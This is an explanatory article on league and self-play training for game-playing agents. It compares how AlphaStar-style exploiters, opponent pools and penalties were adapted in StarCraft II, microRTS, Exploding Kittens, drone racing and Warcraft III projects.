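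Self-play agents sometimes become harder to exploit as they train. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker that trains against its current self with a method designed to approach equilibrium. Agents trained to exploit Solly earned about 1.0 points per round against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, and less against later versions. But these exploiters used a fairly simple learning algorithm, and their scores are only a lower bound on what an opponent can gain. KataGo also seemed almost unbeatable for years before anyone trained an agent specifically to beat it.

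## Leagues with less computing power

In 2018, Tencent's TStarBot1 learned to beat the built-in AI by choosing among hand-written actions. For its successor, TStarBot-X, Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league on 144 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores. AlphaStar had used 3,072 cores of Google's tensor processing units and about 50,000 CPU cores. According to *TStarBot-X*, the smaller system generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained on it at 1/30. The fractions differ because TStarBot-X used each piece of data about five times, while AlphaStar used it twice.

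The researchers also made the task smaller. Their agent plays only Zerg against Zerg on one map, Kairos Junction, and its network has 20 million weights instead of 139 million.

### A copy that kept learning the same attacks

The copy of the league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. These agents started from a supervised agent that won 90% of its games against the Elite bot. In several repetitions, the main agent kept getting stronger but settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The exploiters also used only a few types of units and upgrades, so the whole league lost its variety.

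The main cause was how the exploiters reset. In AlphaStar's league, a main exploiter trains for up to 4 billion steps, or about a day, before it resets to the supervised agent. On Tencent's hardware, that many steps would have taken more than ten days, and the league would have gained very few exploiters. But when the researchers shortened the period, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent before their next reset. The main agent never resets, so the gap grew as training went on.

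In the later, improved league, an exploiter trains for at most 153 million steps, 4% of AlphaStar's limit. The main agent has four times as many graphics processors as an exploiter and completes about 600 million steps in the same day.

Tencent's exploiters also started from a weaker supervised agent than AlphaStar's did. AlphaStar's supervised agent reached Diamond on Blizzard's ladder, while Tencent's lost about half its games against human Platinum players. This difference is barely visible in the two agents' win rates against the built-in Elite bot, which were 96% and 90%.

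An exploiter that loses nearly every game gives the main agent little useful practice. The main agent's only strong opponents are then its own recent versions, which all attack early, so a slower plan usually fails before it can gain any advantage.

The choice of race probably made the collapse more likely. The *guidance to small scale training* for DI-star, an open-source Zerg agent, says that training on Zerg against Zerg at first produces mostly simple rushes. Tencent's researchers counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against humans and found that in Zerg against Zerg it built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens. There were few such games, but they suggest that even the full league had trouble keeping one agent's play varied in this match-up.

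### Exploiters with a head start

Tencent's first remedy was to give the exploiters better and more varied starting points. The researchers trained the supervised agent further on six sets of human games, each centred on one unit or strategy:

- Hydralisks, which can shoot at flying units
- Lurkers, which attack from underground
- Mutalisks, which fly
- the Nydus Network, which moves an army through tunnels
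- Tunneling Claws, an upgrade that lets Roaches move underground
- the worker rush, an attack with workers at the very start

Some exploiters then started from one of these six imitation models and received extra rewards for following its strategy. Such an exploiter only has to learn when and how to use Mutalisks against the current main agent, without first having to discover them by chance.

The second change lets an exploiter continue training from one of its old snapshots instead of starting over. At the end of each training period, the candidates are the snapshots that no later version has continued from. If any of them wins 20% to 50% of its games against the current main agent, the exploiter continues from the one with the win rate closest to 50%. Otherwise, it returns to its imitation model.

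Suppose an exploiter's second snapshot wins more than half its games against the main agent. The third version then starts from the imitation model, because the second is already strong enough. While the third trains, the main agent practises against the second and reduces the second's win rate to 48%. If the third has reached 40% by then, the fourth version continues from the second.

The upper limit prevents a problem seen in earlier trials, where exploiters always continued from the snapshot with the best record against the main agent. Several strong exploiters with nearly the same strategy then joined the league in quick succession, and the main agent's value estimates changed sharply. With the 50% limit, an exploiter stops refining a strategy until the main agent has learned to counter it.

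### Rules for rare decisions

More varied exploiters give the main agent more to learn. For example, to counter Mutalisks it has to build Hydralisks, which first requires upgrading its main base to a Lair and adding another building. A human can read this in the game's instructions, but a network has to find it by trial and error, even though the decisive action may occur only once in thousands of steps.

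The researchers therefore wrote six rules for critical situations. If the main agent sees flying enemies, for instance, it should construct the building for Hydralisks or the one for its own flying units. If it sees Lurkers, it should produce Overseers, which can detect them. The agent still chooses its own actions, but in the situations that the rules cover, training adds a Kullback–Leibler penalty for departing from the rule's choice. If a rule specifies a single action, the penalty is −log of the probability that the agent gives to this action. The penalty is 4.6 at a probability of 1% and 0.7 at 50%, so the agent has a strong incentive to try the action. It can still learn from game results when to do something else.

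### A penalty with a moving reference point

AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from the supervised agent worked less well for Tencent. Tencent's supervised agent was weaker, so the penalty held the main agent close to poor play. Tencent's researchers added a penalty for moving away from the main agent's previous snapshot, which was about 12 hours old. They call this method divergence-augmented policy optimisation.

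The new reference point moves forward with every snapshot, so the agent can move far from where it started, but only in limited steps. The penalty applies during the first four minutes of each game, when an agent usually commits to an opening.

### The 57-day run

The full run combined one main agent with eight exploiters. Six used the specialised imitation models, and the other two used the standard supervised agent. All eight could continue from their earlier snapshots. The main agent played 25% of its games against itself, 60% against past players chosen by PFSP, and 15% against past players it could no longer beat. It therefore played a larger share of its games against stored opponents than AlphaStar's main agents did.

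In 57 days, the league's agents played 25.7 million games. The league saved 583 agents, of which 124 were main agents, 452 were exploiters and 7 were the initial imitation models. The researchers then ran a tournament among half of these agents, with 100 games per pair. The tournament took about 4 million games, nearly a sixth of the number played in training.

Later agents of each type beat earlier ones, and the exploiters stayed competitive with the main agent throughout. On the last day, the main agent won more than half its games against every other agent in the league except a few of the newest exploiters.

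The agent had also learned more than one strategy. It built many Hydralisks against Mutalisks and more Overseers against Lurkers. When an exploiter rushed with Zerglings and Banelings, which explode on contact, the agent responded with the same units. When it played against itself, it preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers, the same army that AlphaStar used.

The researchers switched on the penalty for moving away from the previous snapshot only after day 42, and the whole league then improved much faster. A single run can't show how much of the speedup came from the penalty, so they also ran shorter experiments.

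### Four leagues, one week each

Each short experiment used all the hardware for seven days. The researchers compared the leagues by relative population performance, which DeepMind had used for AlphaStar's exploiters. They applied it to whole leagues and to the main agents alone.

| League | Whole league | Main agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar's league | reference | reference |
| With the new exploiters | slightly better | clearly better |
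| With the rules as well | another slight gain | another slight gain |
| With the moving penalty as well | large gain | large gain |

The new exploiters improved the main agents, whose results matter most, but the league as a whole gained little. One reason is that each new exploiter had only 8 graphics processors, while the copy's exploiters had 16 each. The exploiters could also easily catch up with a main agent that had trained for less than a week. They then passed the 50% limit and went back to their imitation models, much like AlphaStar's exploiters.

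On the last day, the new exploiters used many more types of units, buildings and upgrades than the exploiters in the copy did. The rules also made the main agent take the prescribed actions more often. But the rules cover only six situations, which may be why they added so little strength.

The moving penalty had the largest effect, although it doesn't add variety by itself. Weak exploiters were therefore only part of the small league's problem, and the main agent had also been learning inefficiently. Each league ran only once, and a week is too short to show whether the order would stay the same after two months.

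### Opponents from outside the league

Early main agents from the long run improved steadily against the built-in AI, even though they never played it in league training. Lee and colleagues had found a similar transfer with a much smaller pool, but their pool included scripts and Tencent's league did not. The supervised agent had already learned to beat the Elite bot from human games, so league training improved an existing skill.

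Four expert players also tested the main agent during the last eleven days. It won 35 games and lost one. Two players ranked Master lost 11–0 and 13–0, but they had to play Zerg and specialised in other races. The games against two Grandmasters who specialised in Zerg are stronger evidence. One lost all seven games, and the other won one of five.

The winner said the agent was bad at multitasking and at handling an opponent who multitasks. The agent had the advantage of not having to move a camera to see the map, but the remote connection to the Grandmasters delayed its actions by an extra 0.18 seconds.

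### Exploiters that branch off from the main agent

At about the same time, the Beijing company inspir.ai trained a Terran agent called StarCraft Commander. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020) report in *SCC* that each of its learning agents processed about 800 steps per second, compared with 50,000 in AlphaStar's league. At that rate, the longest-trained main agent processed about 4 billion steps in 58 days. In AlphaStar's league, a single main exploiter could train for up to that many steps before being reset.

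Like Tencent, they found that as the league improved, new exploiters starting from the supervised agent took longer to catch up. They therefore started exploiters from the current main agent and rewarded them for following a particular human strategy.

The main agent could already follow many strategies to some degree. When it had to follow one, it won between 35% and 65% of its games against a version that could choose freely. A strategy at the upper end of this range is a good starting point for an exploiter, which can then specialise in it.

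The Reaper rush is an early Terran raid that human players often use. Exploiters rewarded only for winning had great difficulty learning to carry it out well. With a specific reward for the strategy, they became much stronger, and the main agent learned to defend against them.

Because inspir.ai used less computing power on exploiters, it could train three main agents. The second joined about 15 days after the first and caught up in rating about 15 days later. The third branched off from the first. Their styles differed, so each was a useful opponent for the others.

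Wang and colleagues didn't run AlphaStar's league under the same conditions, so their results don't show how much the branching contributed. Their figures for play against the built-in AI are unusually clear, however. In league training, the agent played only Terran against Terran on the map Triton. The table shows the percentage of games it won against level 10 before and after this training, with 100 games per result.

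| Map | Against Terran | Against Protoss | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 29 → 100 | 10 → 100 | 11 → 99 |
| Kairos Junction | 38 → 100 | 21 → 100 | 23 → 96 |
| Catalyst | 19 → 99 | 8 → 100 | 9 → 96 |

The supervised agent had learned from human games against all three races, but the Catalyst map was new to it. League training improved its results about as much on Catalyst as on Triton. TStarBot1 had practised against level 10, the built-in AI's hardest level, and won at most 81% of its games. The two agents differ in many other ways, but the comparison shows that an agent doesn't need to practise against the built-in AI to beat level 10 almost every time.

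The agent also won five-game matches against four human players. It beat a Diamond player 5–0 after 23 days of training, a Master player 4–1 after 30 days, one Grandmaster 3–2 after 39 days, and another 5–0 after 47 days. In June 2020, it beat the professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each. One of its strategies was to land large numbers of Vikings, Terran aircraft that can also fight on the ground. Human players had rarely done this, and some copied it.

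These matches were short, and a randomly chosen main agent played each game, so opponents had little chance to study a single network. The agent also acted quickly. Its average rose from 250 to about 400 actions per minute during training, with peaks of up to 1,000. Wang and colleagues consider this speed comparable to that of top human players, but the paper on ROA-Star, a later agent from Tencent, criticises the lack of a proper limit on actions per minute.

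### Exploiters with goals

ROA-Star plays Protoss against Protoss on Kairos Junction. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), kept AlphaStar's roles, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. But they gave most of the exploiters a particular human strategy to follow until the next reset. The strategies came from a set of 193, and the main agent's own games determined which ones to use:

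- In 30% of resets, the exploiter starts from the current main agent and receives one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often. It tries to perfect the details.
- In 50% of resets, it starts from the supervised agent and receives one of the strategies that the main agent follows least accurately. It explores plans that the league has neglected.
- In the remaining 20%, it has no assigned strategy, as in AlphaStar's league.

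AlphaStar's reward for following a strategy didn't work well for neglected strategies, because an exploiter could get most of it by building the common units on the strategy's list and leaving out the crucial ones. Huang and colleagues therefore reward correct items only up to the first mistake. They also directly raise the probability of the action that would have been correct.

Tests on six unusual build orders compared the new method with AlphaStar's reward. Exploiters using AlphaStar's reward never completed any of the build orders correctly up to the last item, while those using the new method produced the last item correctly in 50% to 80% of cases.

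The other major change helps the agents find out what the opponent is doing. A separate network learns from human games to predict the opponent's hidden buildings, units and research. Its internal summary becomes an input for every agent in the league. The agents also earn a reward when scouting makes the predictions more accurate.

Huang and colleagues tested this change separately with opponents that each followed one strategy. After five days of training, it raised the main agent's win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points against three of them. Against a strategy built around Stalkers, the win rate rose from 22% to 52%.

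### ROA-Star against a copy of AlphaStar

Huang and colleagues also trained their own copy of AlphaStar's league for ten days on the same hardware. They then matched the main agent of each league against every agent from both leagues.

| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

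The averages are fairly close, but at least one agent beat the copy's main agent in 99% of games, the kind of weakness that exploiters should prevent.

The result also bears on the decline of AlphaStar's exploiters, which may have happened because the main agents had few weaknesses left or because the exploiters had become bad at finding them. The exploiters in Huang and colleagues' copy also became less successful over time. ROA-Star's main agent was stronger, yet its exploiters kept finding ways to compete with it. At this scale, then, weak exploiters explain the decline better than a strong main agent does.

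The original AlphaStar may have suffered less from this problem, because its exploiters had far more training. ROA-Star's main exploiter trains for at most 400 million steps before a reset, a tenth of AlphaStar's limit. If the copy used the same short period, its exploiters had the disadvantage Tencent found in 2020. However, Huang and colleagues point out that in some of the original AlphaStar's published games, Grandmasters easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as a cannon rush.

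### Sixty games against professionals

ROA-Star then faced a harder test against humans than AlphaStar had. Three professionals, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss players worldwide, each played ten games against it, waited a week and played ten more. They could watch recordings during the breaks, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two of them earned more for a win than for a loss.

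The agent won 32 of the 60 games, with results of 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. It led each player at first, but its win rate fell as they got to know it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that kept beating it. They also call the agent superhuman, although these results are closer to an even match, and the humans might have done better in a longer series. Against herO, the second-ranked Protoss player, it won one best-of-three match 2–0 and lost another 1–2.

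The final agent averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, so speed is a less likely explanation for its wins than in SCC's case.

### Using the main agent's own judgement

An exploiter plays against a frozen network whose estimates the researchers can read. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use these estimates to speed up its training. Until the game ends, the exploiter's reward for each action is roughly

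r − αγ max_a Q_main(s′, a),

where r is the normal reward, Q_main is the return that the main agent expects from each action in the new position, and α is a small number such as 0.01. A move that makes the main agent's prospects look worse therefore earns more at once, without waiting for the result. The extra term also includes a constant that keeps it from becoming positive, so that the exploiter can't profit from prolonging a game it is winning.

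Bairamian and colleagues ran their largest experiment on duels in the fighting game For Honor, and didn't test their approach on StarCraft II. The experiment used two graphics processors, no human data and no league exploiters. The first main agent trained against the game's scripted AI until it won 85% of its duels. Each new exploiter then had to reach the same win rate against the current main agent.

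In 100 hours, the league produced 16 successful exploiters with the new reward and 13 with a reward only for winning or losing. After shorter runs with four different rewards, the researchers compared the best main agent from each. The agent that had trained with the new exploiters won 66% to 80% of its duels against the others.

More exploiters didn't always lead to a better main agent, though. A reward for avoiding hits also produced more successful exploiters than the plain reward in its best run, but the resulting main agent won only 33% of its duels against the plain league's main agent. Bairamian and colleagues didn't test any of the agents against humans.

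The method might help a small StarCraft II league, but it depends on the main agent's estimates of its chance of winning. KataGo, the Go program, predicted a win for itself until shortly before the ring attack succeeded. If the main agent had a similar blind spot, its estimates would give the exploiter no early sign that the attack was working.

### DI-star and the cost of a league

DI-star, from the Chinese AI company SenseTime, adopted two of these ideas in a league of four learning agents. One exploiter follows strategies that the developers picked by hand. Late in training, the other exploiters restart from an old main agent, because they could hardly catch up if they restarted from the supervised agent. The developers credit TStarBot-X for this idea. OpenDILab, the same open-source project, also publishes a general league library, in which the main exploiter still always returns to the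 supervised agent (DI-engine, *starcraft player*).

DI-star's developers don't compare their league with a copy of AlphaStar's, and DI-star's results against humans are less well documented than those of the other agents. SenseTime (2022) announced that DI-star had reached parity with top professionals after five weeks and 100 million games, but gave no match scores. According to the project's own description, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, it plays at Master or Grandmaster level. The description also lists four other networks, each with a favourite strategy, such as Mutalisks or a Roach rush. Anyone can download and play against them.

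The table compares the computing power used by the five leagues. The last column gives the number of steps the longest-trained main agent processed, counting repeated use of the same data. The figures for TStarBot-X, DI-star and SCC are calculated from their training speeds.

| League | Race | Processors for the networks | Processor cores | Training time | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | all three | 3,072 TPU cores | 50,400 | 44 days | 190 billion |
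| ROA-Star | Protoss | 256 V100 | 18,400 | 50 days | 44 billion |
| TStarBot-X | Zerg | 144 V100 | 13,440 | 57 days | 33 billion |
| DI-star | Zerg | 128 A100 | about 10,000 | 5 weeks to 2 months | 27 billion |
| SCC | Terran | not given | not given | 58 days | 4 billion |

The two training times for DI-star come from SenseTime's announcement and the project's guide. The guide also lists 2.2 million updates of 1.5 seconds each, which would take 38 days, closer to the announcement's figure.

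ROA-Star needed fewer resources than AlphaStar, but by Huang and colleagues' own figures the difference was smaller than the "orders of magnitude" they report. ROA-Star used slightly more processor cores per learning agent, but its main agent processed almost a quarter as many steps. Much of the saving for the whole league came from training one race instead of three.

These leagues still need a lot of computing power. TStarBot-X's training run would have taken 22 years on a single V100 graphics processor, and ROA-Star's would have taken 35. DI-star's guide includes a version for one PC, but its developers suggest testing that version's supervised agent against only level 3 of the built-in AI. The best result listed for *mini AlphaStar*, the small-scale copy of AlphaStar, is an 85% win rate against level 1.

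The computing power that leagues need may partly explain why few new StarCraft II leagues seem to have appeared since ROA-Star. DI-star's code last changed in March 2025, according to Good First Issue's *opendilab repositories*. Much of the newer work on the game uses language models instead. In *Adaptive Command* (2025), for example, a language model adjusts an agent's policy during play.

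## Training on scripted opponents and past snapshots together

Some projects train against both scripts and snapshots, because an agent early in training can win its first games against a weak script, while snapshots keep getting stronger as the agent improves. Lee and colleagues seeded their pool with simple scripted agents in 2018. Several projects from 2026 combine the two more systematically, in games that take much less compute to run than StarCraft II. Two of them also trained a version with less practice against fixed opponents, or none, which shows more directly what such opponents add.

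### A curriculum and a league in microRTS

microRTS is a real-time strategy game reduced to its basics for research. Workers collect resources and construct bases and barracks, and barracks produce three kinds of soldiers. Light units usually beat Ranged units, Ranged units beat Heavy units, and Heavy units beat Light units, so the game has rock-paper-scissors built in. It also has an annual competition, which has left researchers with a stock of strong scripted bots.

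In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained two agents from scratch against the same opponents. Each agent played 56 games at a time, 40 against scripted bots and 16 against a league, so about 71% of its experience came from playing scripted bots. The table shows how the 40 scripted games were divided in each of five phases.

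| Scripted bot | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly random play | 24 | 18 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Worker rush | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Light rush | – | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| rojo | – | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| mayari (2021 winner) | – | – | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| coacAI (2020 winner) | – | – | – | 8 | 14 |
| TMA (2024 winner) | – | – | – | 8 | 8 |
| Training steps | 24M | 24M | 48M | 72M | 72M |

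The phases change on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's win rate. This is simpler than the Nanjing group's thought-game, where the agent moved up only after winning 95% of its games. However, a fixed schedule can move an agent on too early or too late. The agent keeps playing a few games against most of the weak bots until the end, which partly protects it from forgetting how to beat them.

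The league contains one strong fixed agent and at most eight snapshots. The fixed agent, agent_sota, is a network from *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontanon and colleagues, 2021). It trained for about 60 hours on one machine and beat every past competition bot its developers tried, but only on a single map. Leenders and colleagues ran half of their training games on that map. On the other two maps, agent_sota loses even to the nearly random bot, so it was a strong opponent in only about half of its games.

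A new snapshot joins the league every 200 updates, or about every 5.7 million steps. The league picks opponents with the weight p(1 − p), one of AlphaStar's two PFSP weightings, where p is the learner's estimated win rate over its last 32 games against that opponent. The estimate adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss:

p = (wins + 1) / (games + 2).

A new snapshot starts at p = 0.5, which gives it the highest weight, 0.25. An opponent that has lost 32 games in a row has p = 0.97 and a weight of 0.03. The weight never reaches zero, so the formula never divides by zero. The league also draws 10% of opponents evenly from all members, which guarantees each member of a nine-member league at least 1.1% of the games.

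Suppose the learner wins half its games against agent_sota, 60% against each of four newer snapshots and 90% against each of four older ones. It then plays agent_sota in 15% of its league games, each newer snapshot in 15% and each older one in 6%.

When a ninth snapshot arrives, the league removes the one that the learner beats most often, counting only snapshots with at least five recorded games. If none has that many, it removes the oldest. It never removes agent_sota. As long as the agent improves steadily, the easiest snapshot is normally the oldest, so the rule acts like a first-in, first-out queue. When an old snapshot is harder to beat than a newer one, which is a sign of cycling or forgetting, the rule instead keeps the old one until the agent has learned to beat it.

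But a snapshot can't rejoin the league once it has been removed. If the agent later forgets how to beat it, league games won't show it unless another opponent plays in a similar way. Over the whole run, about 41 snapshots were added and at least 33 had to be removed, whereas AlphaStar's league kept all its players.

### The same opponents, two different agents

The first agent, flat PPO, receives no instructions about how to play. The second receives commands, such as to train Heavy units or more workers, and earns extra rewards for following them. The commands are random for the first 40% of training. After that, a separate program picks the commands in a gradually increasing share of games, up to 60%, choosing ones that have worked against similar opponents.

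Leenders and colleagues then froze both agents and tested them on one of the training maps, with 100 games against each opponent. The table lists the opponents from strongest to weakest and gives the percentage of decided games that each agent won.

| Opponent | Met in training | Flat PPO | With commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | no | 1 | 34 |
| TMA | yes | 100 | 95 |
| agent_sota | yes | 61 | 93 |
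| obiBotKenobi | no | 55 | 97 |
| mayari | yes | 100 | 98 |
| coacAI | yes | 98 | 100 |
| droplet | no | 96 | 96 |
| aggrobot | no | 99 | 97 |
| Worker rush | yes | 98 | 97 |
| Light rush | yes | 98 | 100 |
| Ranged rush | no | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy rush | no | 100 | 100 |

Both agents beat the four weaker held-out opponents almost every time. The two strongest, obiBotKenobi and RAISocketAI, a learned agent that won the 2023 competition, were much harder for flat PPO. Strength explains this only for RAISocketAI. By Leenders and colleagues' ratings for this map, TMA is stronger than obiBotKenobi and would win about 62% of the games between them. Yet flat PPO, which had trained against TMA but not obiBotKenobi, won every game against TMA and barely more than half against obiBotKenobi.

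Flat PPO beat TMA by attacking with its workers. In 99 of the 100 recorded games, they destroyed TMA's barracks and then its base within 425 time steps, and the 100 games played out in only six different ways. Flat PPO made the same attack against RAISocketAI and lost 98 of 100 games. It had learned a tactic that worked against one script, much as agents on SMAC do, even though it had trained against seven scripts, a strong learned agent and its own past versions.

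The agent with commands trained against the same opponents but won 97% of its games against obiBotKenobi and 34% against RAISocketAI. It did about as well when the researchers fixed one set of commands for a whole game, so the advantage didn't come from switching plans. Ordering more workers and an army of Light units was close to the best choice against every opponent except coacAI. Leenders and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from training with commands. Random commands made the agent practise all three kinds of armies even when its current opponents gave it no reason to. AlphaStar's rewards for following human strategies had a similar purpose.

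The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scripts from that of self-play, because both agents trained on the same mixture and no version of either trained on scripts or self-play alone. Each agent also had only one training run, which took about 120 hours for flat PPO and 180 for the other, so part of the gap between them may be luck. The results do show that a mixed set of opponents doesn't by itself prevent overfitting.

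### Rank inside the league and strength outside it

Ananda Kumar's study of Exploding Kittens varies how much the agent practices against fixed opponents. In one of its five training recipes, each time an opponent is drawn, there is a 40% chance that the draw is limited to the fixed opponents and excludes the agent's own snapshots. A second recipe is identical except that it lacks this 40% rule.

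With the 40% minimum, fixed opponents made up well over 40% of all draws, because they could also come up in the other 60%. If they make up 31% of those remaining draws, as they did late in training under another recipe, their total share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.31, or 59%. The measured share in the last tenth of training was 58% in one run and 60% in another.

The table compares all five recipes. The middle columns give the percentage of games won against two language models, a player that moves at random, and a rule-based bot. The last column gives the average place in a tournament of the 20 highest-rated agents, ranked by the number of opponents each beat.

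| Fixed opponents in the pool | Share of games late in training | Language models | Random player | Rule-based bot | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 varied, with the 40% minimum | 58–60% | 92.7 | 93.9 | 97.3 | 17.7 |
| 30 varied, no minimum | not recorded | 85.2 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 14.0 |
| 26 trained with the algorithm GRPO | 30–31% | 88.4 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| 26 trained with PPO | 28–31% | 87.0 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 18.0 |
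| Random player only | 3% | 87.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 10.0 |

The recipe with the minimum came first against all four outside opponents but next to last in the tournament. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own snapshots learns to beat strong players that play as it does, which are the players it meets in the tournament. An agent that keeps playing different opponents learns to handle unfamiliar play.

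However, the random player and the rule-based bot were also in the training pool, so only the two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, were held out. The minimum clearly helped against these two. The amount of practice against fixed opponents doesn't explain the results in the other rows, though, because the agents in the last row played almost only their own snapshots and still beat the language models more often than the agents with 30 fixed opponents and no minimum did.

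The evidence is also limited, despite the 1.3 million evaluation games. Only three agents trained with the minimum reached the final 20, and all three are snapshots from a single training run. Ananda Kumar tested only a 40% minimum, so the best share is unknown.

### Three criteria, three winners

It is unclear which agent in this study is the best. Ananda Kumar compares three criteria, and in a larger tournament of 50 agents, the top agent under each criterion comes from a different training recipe.

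The agent that won the largest share of its games, 58.5%, ranks first by an Elo-type rating. It came from the recipe with 30 fixed opponents and no minimum. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent but 37% against its hardest. It had a losing record against 11 of its 49 opponents, so it ranks eighth by number of opponents beaten.

The agent that beat the most opponents, 47 of 49, came from the GRPO recipe. It won only 57.0% of its games, and its win rate against each opponent stayed between 49% and 70%. An agent can beat more opponents than another while winning fewer games. For example, an agent that beats two opponents 70–30 and loses to two others 45–55 wins 57.5% of its games but beats only half its opponents. One that beats three opponents 52–48 and loses to a fourth 48–52 wins only 51% of its games but beats three of its four opponents.

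The third criterion, the win rate against the language models, favours two agents trained with the 40% minimum, which both won 92.8%.

No method of counting can remove the disagreement entirely, because the game is partly cyclic. In 15% of the possible groups of three among the top 20 agents, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so any ranking gets at least one of the results wrong.

Win rate is a reasonable measure for anonymous ladder games, where opponents come at random. If opponents can study the agent before choosing a strategy, its worst result matters more, so the GRPO agent is the safer choice.

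That agent also weakens the case for a strict trade-off, although the trade-off does appear in the averages of the recipes. It beat every opponent in the tournament of 20 and won 92.2% of its games against the language models, too close to 92.8% to count as a difference with 400 games per agent. Across the 20 agents, tournament placement was almost uncorrelated with strength against the language models, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

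### A fixed pool for racing drones

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between training against a mixed pool of opponents and training against an agent's own past versions. In this study, small quadrotors race through seven gates at up to 22 metres per second. A drone that hits a gate, a wall or another drone is out of the race.

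The learning agent trains in simulated races with four drones. With a probability of 75%, its opponents come from its own snapshots, which it saves every 100 training rounds, for about 55 in total. The chance of drawing the k-th snapshot is proportional to k^0.9, so by the end the newest is about 37 times as likely as the first. The other 25% of draws come from 20 fixed policies that the researchers had trained beforehand:

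- Four learned to fly alone as fast as possible and don't react to other drones.
- Sixteen are from various stages of a run in which four separate networks learned together in the same races.

The researchers also trained an agent only against its own snapshots. They then ran 64,000 simulated races that mixed agents from all their training methods. The agent trained only against its own snapshots finished about 80% of the course on average, with an average lap of 5.06 seconds. The agent with the fixed pool completed more of the course than any other and had a faster average lap, at 4.96 seconds.

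The mixed fields somewhat favoured the agent with the fixed pool, since they included the two types of drone in that pool, those trained alone and those trained in groups. A second test avoids this by racing each agent against copies of itself. With four drones, the number used in training, both agents completed about 90% of the course. As the field grew to eight, the agent with the fixed pool declined less, though its average completion still fell to 56%.

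The fixed opponents had serious weaknesses. Four copies of a drone trained alone all choose the same racing line and have an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate. Networks trained together almost never hit each other, but average completion drops to about 60% when one races copies of itself, because each had adapted to its particular partners. Both types were still useful in the pool. Geles and colleagues think the drones trained alone gave an agent experience with risky flying that its own snapshots don't offer, and that the others added unfamiliar racing lines.

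The finished agent also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, although it had never raced a human in training. In five one-on-one races, it completed every lap, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average. In four races against three copies of the agent at once, Schaepper averaged 58% and the copies 92%. These races show that the agent can cope with a human opponent, but not how much the fixed pool contributed, because Schaepper didn't race the agent trained only on its own history.

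In the simulated races, the drones trained alone won most often because they were the fastest whenever they didn't crash. They would be the better choice if only first place counted.

### A scripted opponent with an adjustable income

Researchers can also keep one script and vary its strength. *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* (Voss, 2026) describes an agent for Warcraft III, an older Blizzard strategy game, that a developer called ToraxXx presented on Reddit. During training, the system kept adjusting the built-in AI's income so that the agent won about half its games. The trained agent wins 90% of its games against the game's "insane" AI, which sees the whole map and collects double the normal income.

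Adjusting a scripted opponent's income to keep the agent's win rate near 50% keeps a single script useful throughout training, because the agent never starts winning every game. PFSP gets close to the same win rate by picking a well-matched opponent from a pool, if the pool has one. The developer can adjust income in steps as small as they like, while the difficulty levels of StarCraft II's built-in AI are much coarser.

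The opponent's income also provides a measure of progress that self-play lacks. An agent that wins 50% of its games against an opponent with double income is clearly stronger than one that struggles against an opponent with normal income.

With more income, the script still builds the same things, only sooner and in larger numbers, so the agent may still learn to exploit its predictable behavior. The handicap can also change which plan is best. If the script's double income would win it any long game, an early rush may be the agent's only good option, although a slower plan might be better against a human with a normal income.

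Voss calls the method self-play but doesn't say how many games the agent played against itself and how many against the built-in AI, or whether it trained on both at once. The result therefore can't show what self-play added. The 90% win rate is also against an opponent the agent trained against, and Voss gives no results against humans or other bots. Still, the agent trained on one desktop computer without human games, which makes the method interesting for people who can't afford league training.

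### How much of this applies to StarCraft II

In these projects, fixed opponents gave the agent games it could win early in training and exposed it to styles of play that its own snapshots didn't contain.

AlphaStar didn't need easy opponents to get started, because its league began with only supervised agents, which already played at a good human level. A StarCraft II project without human games would need easy opponents, as the Nanjing group and Tencent did in 2018, and probably ready-made actions like theirs. An agent can get a first win by chance far more easily in microRTS, where it can see the whole map and has only four types of mobile units to control.

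Fixed opponents for the second role are harder to find in StarCraft II than in microRTS, where past competitions provide strong bots with different styles. AlphaStar's league would rarely have drawn the Elite bot under a weight of p(1 − p), because the supervised agent already beat it almost every time. The networks that DI-star's developers have published would be better candidates, as would the programs that coding agents now write, the best of which beat level 10 almost every time. Neither has served as a fixed opponent in a published StarCraft II league.

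The small pool in microRTS is also weak evidence for StarCraft II. Leenders and colleagues didn't test more than eight snapshots, and StarCraft II has many more strategies that can beat each other in cycles. StarCraft II also has fog of war, so an agent that has practised against many styles must first find out which one it is facing.

The games' goals also matter, since drones racing each other all benefit from avoiding collisions, while a StarCraft II opponent benefits from every weakness it finds. Exploding Kittens involves so much luck that even the undefeated agent won only 54.5% of its games in the final tournament, so small differences in skill can change the agents' ranking.

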